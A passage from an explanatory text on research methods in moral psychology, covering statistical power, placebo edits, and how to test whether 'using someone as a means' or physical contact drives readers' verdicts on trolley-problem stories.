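These figures apply to one story, or to several stories in which the effect is the same. Suppose instead that the true effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 10. If the researcher divides the 250 judges per version among five stories, the sampling error of 3.5 points combines with the variation between stories to give a standard error of

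√(3.5² + 10²/5) ≈ 5.7 points.

The power to show that the average differs from zero is then only about 40%. Restoring it to 80% would take at least 16 stories and 500 judges per version.

The placebo edits need large groups too. If 85% of judges permit the act in both versions, with 250 judges per version, the 95% confidence interval for the placebo's effect extends about 6 points either way. A nonsignificant result would therefore be compatible with a placebo effect more than half as large as the 10-point effect of means.

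### Four possible results

An edit moves verdicts if its effect is clearly larger than the placebo's. It doesn't move them if the confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. Any other result is inconclusive.

| Which feature moves verdicts? | What the result supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Only means | The induced principle over the contact principle | Rivals that the researcher has not tested |
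| Only contact | The contact principle; means merely accompanied contact | Whether touching or personal force matters |
| Both | Neither principle alone | Whether the effects add up or interact |
| Neither, in any background | A different explanation for the original 55-point gap | Whether readers noticed the edits, and what else differed in the original cases |

The researcher should look at each background before choosing a row, because two features that matter only together have no effect when she adds just one of them.

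If only contact affects verdicts, the induced principle may still predict verdicts on cases like the original eight, where means and contact occur together, but it fails in any collection where one occurs without the other.

The invented figures belong in the third row. A better principle would be "People are less willing to permit a rescue that uses someone as a means, especially if the agent also touches him." Since the researcher wrote this principle after seeing the results, she should test it on new stories. Otherwise she has just fitted another principle to verdicts she already knows, although this time the cases separate using someone as a means from touching him.

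### What remains open after a principle passes

Even if the edit passes every check and using someone as a means makes readers less willing to permit the act in story after story, the cause may be their horror at picturing a body stopping a trolley. That reaction doesn't require a principle about means, and an equally gruesome side effect might affect them just as much.

To test this, the researcher could write each version once in vivid detail and once in plain language. If the means factor lowers permission by 30 points in the vivid stories and 12 in the plain ones, much of the effect depends on the vivid description. The remaining 12 points might still involve an emotion, since readers can still imagine the scene when the language is plain.

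Facts that readers infer can also affect their verdicts. Readers may think that an agent who uses someone's body must want that person dead, and condemn the agent for that wish. The researcher could add stories in which the agent needs the victim's body to stop the trolley but sincerely expects the victim to survive. If the effect disappears, "Do not use people as means" is the wrong description of the readers' principle, even though using the victim as a means changed verdicts in every earlier pair.

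A pass also doesn't show that any particular person follows the principle. The two groups of judges described earlier gave identical percentages in all four trolley cases, although only group A included anyone who followed the means principle. To tell such groups apart, the researcher has to give each person several pairs without contact and several with it. Someone who follows the means principle changes their verdict in both kinds of pair. Someone who objects when either feature is present changes it only in the pairs without contact, and someone who objects only when both are present changes it only in the pairs with contact.

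With enough pairs, she can distinguish a rule from inconsistency. A judge who ignores means but still turns against the act by chance in 10% of pairs has about a 1.6% chance of doing so in at least three of six independent pairs. Each judge sees one set of six pairs without contact and another with it, so among 1,000 such judges, about 31 would appear to respond to means in just one of the two backgrounds, and probably none would in both. But six pairs of each kind make 24 similar stories, and many people would notice what they had in common, so she would have to mix in unrelated cases and spread the stories over several sessions.
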